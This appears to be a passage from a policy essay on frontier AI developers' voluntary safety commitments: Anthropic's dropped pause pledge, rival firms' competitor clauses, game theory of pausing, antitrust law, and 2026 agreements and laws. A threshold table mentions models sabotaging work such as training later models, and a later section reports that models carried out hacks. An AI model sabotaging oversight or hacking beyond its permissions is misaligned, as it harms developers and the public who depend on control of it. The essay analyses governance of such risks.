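| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
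| Help expert teams make new and worse weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise governments | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security that could stop most governments |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' behaviour, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that models will not do this in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
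| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all important development work, test models' behaviour and publish the results | Make a strong argument that neither governments, insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic says it will promote the recommendations but cannot commit to following them on its own. Williams and Freund note that the company kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones.

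In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover some models that only its staff use. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on the policy, must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk from other companies' models.

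Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. These are roughly models that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of a large, top-tier research team. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will hold such a model back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also hold one back if all competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies if even one competitor close behind lacks strong safeguards.

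Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but it did not promise to pause. Later that month it let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which gives an outside body some real power. Anthropic had earlier promised to show the full reports to all staff with regular security clearance, but in the July version it promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It must also disclose in general terms when it has removed something from the public version of a report.

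Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. Under one part of the July version, the threshold is met if AI progress is twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible cause. It is not met if progress stays at its old pace, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway acceleration and admits that this has been difficult to define. It would also be difficult to measure, since METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method.

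### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to competition. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic near the frontier, and Anthropic's managers and shareholders have a strong incentive to believe this.

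Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new version, including that the thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Karnofsky thinks that a company pausing alone on such evidence would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

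Anthropic also blamed the political climate, saying that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth. Some future safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

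Karnofsky argues that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause, at great cost and, he thinks, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not that capable, or that the safeguards would be good enough. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. But German banks underestimated risk when a high estimate meant holding more capital, and a pause would cost an AI developer much more. Removing the requirement to pause makes it easier for a company to report high risk honestly, but such a report no longer forces it to stop.

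### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics say Anthropic broke its promise to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that many people had relied on the company's promises when making important decisions. Critics can also point to the 2023 text, in which Anthropic considered and rejected dangerous rivals as an excuse for not pausing. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected that pausing would do so.

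Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He never considered a voluntary pause a central aim of such policies, which he helped design in 2023. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. He accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and says Anthropic is responsible for that.

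The critics are right about the 2023 promise. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, and the 2024 exception would have let it lower its safeguards anyway. But someone who joined or defended the company because of the original text could not have expected either change.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also welcome the reports on internal models. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and makes other companies more likely to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They add that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also argue that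 if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

### The other developers' clauses

Anthropic's rivals had also left themselves ways out of their commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires the company to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. But it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

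That last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other, but it does not protect them from a company with no safeguards, because it is easy to be more protective than that company.

Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind could pause development or release if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, or it could take other steps such as more precise testing. In the February 2025 version, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what other organisations did. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later.

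Meta's February 2025 framework committed more firmly to pausing, saying that Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. But a model poses a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A danger that another company's model had already created would arguably not count, so the definition may work as a competitor clause.

### Two firms decide whether to pause

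A small example shows when such conditional promises can work. Two firms each choose whether to pause or race. The table gives one firm's payoff, which includes its profits and its interest in avoiding a disaster.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Firm races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose first that a firm gets 4 if it races while its rival pauses. Each firm then does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. A pledge to pause if the other firm does is no help by itself, because a firm can make the pledge, keep training in secret and get the 4.

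To change this, somebody has to detect and punish cheating. Cheating gains the firm 1, so the penalty must be more than 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and more than 10 if they catch one in ten.

The rival can penalize cheating by racing too, if the pause lasts long enough. Suppose the firms agree to pause for ten months, and each earns 3 a month while both keep the agreement, for a total of 30. A firm that cheats from the start earns 4 a month until its rival notices and starts racing, and 1 a month after that. If the rival takes six months to notice, the cheater earns 28, less than it would have earned by keeping the agreement. If the rival takes seven months, the cheater earns 31. Even with faster detection, a firm gains by cheating near the end, when the rival has no time left to respond, so a pause with a fixed end date is hard to sustain this way.

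If the payoff from racing alone is only 2, a firm's best reply to a rival that pauses is to pause too. The firm should then pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to pause. It still needs some assurance that the rival will do so, such as a credible inspection, but no one has to punish a firm that races.

Karnofsky doubts that AI fits either version, because he believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. That alone does not rule out the version in which racing alone is worth 4, since a rival there would also exploit a lone pause. His objection is stronger if those companies would not want a joint pause either. A company in third place might get 1 if everyone paused, because it would stay in third place, and 2 if everyone raced. It would refuse to sign even if it were sure the others would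 pause.

The answer probably depends on what the firms have promised to do. Blocking requests about biological weapons is a fairly small burden, and a company that doesn't block them risks a scandal, so racing alone may well have a lower payoff than joining in. Anthropic found that it could adopt its ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for its rivals, and some other companies adopted similar classifiers. A pause of several months is much closer to the version where racing alone has a payoff of 4, because a rival could use the time to win customers and improve its next model. Anthropic seems to agree. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports its view that a pause could hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. One of the critics, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, doubted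 that Anthropic was sincere and thought its chief executive wanted to continue at full speed.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Competition law makes a joint pause harder to arrange. American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. Developers that agreed not to release new models for six months could be accused of illegally limiting output.

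A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

Regulators have reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals, because rivals can also agree to do less for the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

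Other kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. American courts generally weigh the benefits of an industry safety standard against its effect on competition, and in 2014 the US competition authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

Competitor clauses are probably lawful, because a developer that decides by itself to pause if its rivals do has made no agreement with them. Difficulty arises when the payoff from racing alone is 4, because the firms then need to inspect each other's training plans and punish anyone who speeds up, as a cartel does to hold down production. A government could avoid this problem by ordering the pause itself. American law generally protects competitors that lobby the government together, so developers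 can jointly ask for such an order even if they could not safely agree on a pause among themselves.

### The pauses of 2026

Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. OpenAI paused after an accident, whereas a company that makes a pause pledge is supposed to stop before one happens. The pause was also short, since OpenAI had begun training a more powerful model by the end of August.

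Anthropic also slowed some work that summer after its models carried out hacks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that these "temporary pace changes" were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies, and said the companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

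On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

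Anthropic did this nine months after dropping its pause pledge, so a company can evidently hold back for a few weeks without having promised to. The delay is also evidence against the strongest form of Karnofsky's argument, that no frontier company will slow down by itself. However, he was talking about slowing down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's.

The six-week training delay may not be significant. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most about 7 per cent of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its rivals have not agreed to stop theirs.

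## Does voluntary compliance depend on the threat of law?

Anthropic delayed a training run on its own, but its chief executive also wants a law that would slow its rivals. Firms more often make promises in order to avoid a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, the public has to inform itself, organise and lobby to get a law passed. If firms do enough voluntarily, a law would add too little to justify that effort, so the public never campaigns for one.

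Suppose a law would provide safety worth 10 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost the public 4, for a net gain of 6. If firms voluntarily provide safety worth 6, the law would add only 4, which just covers the cost of the campaign, so the public gains nothing by campaigning. The public ends up as well off as it would have been with the law. The firms do better, because they provide less safety than the law would have required and don't have to fight a campaign.

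How much safety firms offer voluntarily depends on how easily the public could get a law passed. Suppose the law would be worth 10 to the public. If campaigning for it would cost 8, the public would gain only 2 overall, so firms can prevent the campaign by offering safety worth 2. If the campaign would cost more than 10, there is no threat of a law and firms need not offer anything.

The public can lose from this bargain if it cannot see what firms do. Firms that promise safety worth 6 and deliver 1 still prevent the campaign, and the public gets 1 instead of 6. Firms can also weaken a law they can't stop. Suppose they provide safety worth 2, which persuades legislators to settle for a law that brings the total to 7. The public still campaigns, because the law adds 5 and the campaign costs 4, but it ends up with 3 instead of 6. The bargain also leaves out anyone who could not have campaigned,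 such as people in other countries.

Maxwell and his co-authors found that toxic releases fell more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. They used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. This measure is rough because firms in those states may have had other reasons to clean up.

### Persuasion first, closure last

A regulator's threat can work even if it is rarely carried out. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described how in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) calls a central work in the field. Under their "enforcement pyramid", a regulator first explains a rule and tries to persuade the firm to follow it. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally takes away the firm's licence, which closes the business.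 If the firm reforms, the regulator treats it more gently again. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there.

Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion because managers have mixed motives. Many want to be responsible, and a regulator that begins with a fine may turn them into opponents who look for loopholes. Others comply only when it is profitable, and they will exploit a regulator that never goes beyond persuasion. The regulator usually can't tell which kind it is facing, so it should begin gently and get tougher with firms that cheat. This is also cheaper than taking every case to court.

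The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only penalty is closure is very unlikely to close a firm over a late report, and firms know this. But the top step is necessary too. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, accepts that the approach needs a big stick and that big sticks are expensive.

The approach works less well if a firm expects to deal with the regulator only once, since it has no reason to build goodwill. An AI developer that thinks it is about to win a decisive race could reason the same way. The regulator needs the power to stop such a firm's activity, because a fine would come too late to matter.

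### Firms that joined and firms that followed through

The EPA attached no penalties to its 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals and said firms that joined would get no relief from inspections. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) tested whether they did anyway, using data on 319 manufacturers and 1,257 of their plants from 1989 to 1995.

Firms that had recently faced enforcement action were more likely to join. In 1989 or 1990, regulators had taken action under the clean air law against 42 per cent of the joiners, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Much of this gap is due to size, because joiners had about seven times as many employees on average. After adjusting for size and other differences, Innes and Sam estimate that a recent enforcement action made a firm about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Firms were also more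 likely to join if they operated in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members, as Maxwell and his co-authors would expect. Selling directly to consumers made no significant difference.

By 1995, joining had cut inspections of a firm's plants by 26 or 37 per cent, depending on the statistical model, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. These estimates account for how much each plant polluted, so lower pollution alone does not explain the reductions.

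It is less certain that the EPA got much in return. Innes and Sam estimate that joining cut firms' releases by more than 45 per cent of their 1990 level. But in their raw data, releases fell by 50 per cent at joiners and 34 per cent at other firms between 1991 and 1995, a gap of 16 percentage points. The 45 per cent estimate depends heavily on how the model adjusts for differences between firms. At least 70 per cent of the estimated effect came in 1992, the first full year, which is very quick if firms had to redesign their processes.

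Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, compared plants within firms that had joined the programme, using 2,034 plants owned by 197 firms. Some plants had also made their own commitment to the programme, but this was not associated with lower releases. The result suggests that an extra promise with no reward or penalty attached achieves little. It does not directly contradict Innes and Sam, because a firm's promise could have led it to clean up all its plants. A review of voluntary programmes in Resources (2007), a research institute's magazine, found no convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements.

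Regulators may also reward firms for joining a voluntary scheme that does not make anybody safer. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that chemical companies in Responsible Care had fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are those not triggered by an accident or complaint. Members' overall chance of an inspection did not fall, but they received this leniency even though evidence on pollution suggests the scheme had little effect. If joining a scheme earns a firm less scrutiny, membership can weaken the pressure on the firm to keep its commitments.

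Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what firms did after promising to police themselves. They sampled American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that look for, report and fix their own violations, and some of the plants had committed to doing this.

Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitment to self-regulate if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

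The findings about explicit threats and close supervision are consistent. A firm that signs up to end a particular threat achieves that by signing, so it has less reason to keep working at compliance than a firm that expects regular inspections. Firms that volunteer without a threat may also be more committed from the start, which could explain part of the result. Either way, regulators should be wary of promises that a firm makes during a scandal.

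### The Joint Commitment

AI companies made their most important promise of 2026 in roughly those circumstances. At the end of September, two months after news of the Hugging Face hack, the heads of leading developers met President Trump and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the commitment's four main points (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

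| What each company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An internal safety team with enough authority to stop models from hacking | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside body to assess its models and safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | 31 January 2027 |
| An independent committee of the board that reviews progress on those controls | 31 January 2027 |

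Stan (2026) gives the same dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* but names SpaceX, xAI's parent company, as the signatory.

The Joint Commitment has only the bottom step of the enforcement pyramid, since the companies announced no penalties for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". LaCasse calls the new deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which calls the whole accord nonbinding.

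The agreement is still easier to check than the White House promises of 2023. By February 2027, journalists will be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor and a board committee. They will find it much harder to learn whether the auditor sees anything important or whether the committee has ever stopped a project. Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators in place before the task force set the deadline, so the other signatories probably have more to do to meet the auditor requirement.

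Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

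The threat of law may have produced the agreement. The threat from Congress was weak in September, because Trump opposed a federal law and the Speaker of the House of Representatives said that legislators' earlier proposals on AI had become obsolete. But several states had passed laws, and OpenAI had just been sued over the hack. The Democrats then won the midterm elections in November, and the companies accepted deadlines a month later. This timing fits the theory of Maxwell and his co-authors, though a task force might well have needed two months to agree on dates anyway.

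The agreement could harm the public in the way their theory describes if it leads Congress to pass a weaker law or override state laws, as some members have already tried to do. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters the agreement was "a start".

Some of the same companies signed a looser document, the Dumfries House Principles, in Britain in early December. The principles came out of a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted them. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories. The ten principles include making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control. It is unclear whether they bind anyone, and they are too general for an outsider to catch a company breaking them.

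### A voluntary code with a law behind it

Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the code has much more force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do this.

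A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets the Act. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies must show compliance in their own way and should expect more requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but it must still obey the Act.

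Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of fines gives firms a reason to sign the code that Responsible Care never provided, and the regulator can act if they sign and then ignore it.

The safety chapter also contains a version of the pause pledge. A signatory must itself decide in advance what level of severe risk is acceptable, and may not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. It must justify that level to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge it.

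### A duty to publish and a duty to be safe

American states have turned some of the developers' earlier promises into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bars them from making materially false statements about how well they are following their framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

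New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws mostly create a duty to publish a policy and follow it, rather than a duty to be safe. Suppose a developer's policy is to withhold any model with more than a 5 per cent chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. Its tests of a new model suggest a 4 per cent chance, and it releases the model. The developer has published its policy, followed it and reported honestly. Under a duty to be safe, a regulator could decide that 4 per cent is too high and block the release, much as the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft.

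New York's legislature came close to imposing such a duty. In 2025 it passed a bill that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

A developer that must publish its safety standards can also lower them. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a changed framework and explain the change, but not to keep the stricter version. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after the law took effect.

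One reasonable argument for starting with publication is that nobody yet knows how to measure many of these risks, so a legislature that set a limit today would probably choose a bad one. Another is that published frameworks let regulators compare developers' methods and copy the best into later rules. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a slightly stronger approach called enforced self-regulation. Each firm would write its own rules, but a regulator would have to approve them and could punish the firm for breaking them. California penalizes developers for breaking their own rules but doesn't require a regulator to approve those rules.

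State penalties are small for the largest companies. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to pay a $1 million penalty about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. A state penalty may still hurt a company beyond the money it loses, because a public finding that it lied about safety could frighten customers and help people sue it.

### When a broken promise is a deceptive claim

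The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish a company for misleading consumers with a claim that no law required it to make. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sold AI-based scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. Under the settlement, Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

The same power could apply to an AI developer that advertised safeguards it did not have. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it does not show that either company deceived anyone. At the September meeting, Trump had named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball noted that he left out the FTC.

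This kind of enforcement suits some promises better than others. The FTC generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. A promise about biological weapons may fail that test, because it may not affect anyone's decision to buy a subscription. Vague promises are also safer for the company, because they are hard to prove false.

Companies may respond to enforcement by promising less. State laws that make a framework compulsory limit this problem because companies can't stay silent, though they can still word their frameworks carefully. Investors may add some pressure in the other direction. Anthropic has published a prospectus for its stock-market listing, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements in such a document.

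### What the new proposals would change

Some people want the AI industry to have a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers. Developers would fund it and supply much of its expertise. To work like FINRA, it would also need compulsory membership, the power to punish members and oversight by a government agency. Without these, it would look more like Responsible Care in its early years. Bill Gates prefers a separate government regulator and, LaCasse reports, urged Congress in December to create one.

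Amodei set out a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block training it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

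The power to block training would create something close to a duty to be safe and would supply the top step of the pyramid. The waiting period would bind every developer at once, so none would gain on the others, and they would not need a private agreement that might count as a cartel. This helps explain why a company would ask for a law that restricts it, a request that the model of Maxwell and his co-authors doesn't predict.

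A less flattering explanation is that regulation can protect the companies already at the top. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls its own regulator. The worry is reasonable because few people outside the big developers understand frontier models well, so a new regulator would hire from those developers and rely on them for information. An industry-run body would be even more vulnerable to capture, and might settle for rules that every member could already meet, as the American Petroleum Institute did with offshore drilling.

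To counter regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public-interest groups the information that the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations and the right to take a firm to court when the regulator does not. Braithwaite, in *responsive regulation*, warns that without such outsiders "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power". For AI, the outsiders could include researchers who have no contracts with developers. This would make capture harder, but somebody has to choose the groups, and the companies would lobby over the choice. A purely voluntary system would not avoid the problem, since the developers would write all the rules themselves.

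Small companies could suffer even if nobody intends it. A $5 million annual audit takes 1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 10 per cent from one that earns $50 million. New York deals with this by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million. The exemption protects competition, but a small company with enough computing power could still train a dangerous model. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would catch that company, but the company would then have to pay for tests that its larger rivals can afford more easily.

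The loss of speed is the hardest objection to answer because the plan is partly meant to slow developers down. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months and could do nothing useful while it waited, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half. In practice it would keep working with its older models, so the delay would be shorter. Patients and customers would wait longer for any benefits, and foreign developers outside the law would have time to catch up. Supporters can reply that the waiting period applies only to much stronger models and that a serious accident could delay the industry for longer. That reply is convincing for rivals inside the United States, but for a foreign rival that does not slow down, its strength depends on how large the American lead is and whether other governments adopt similar rules.
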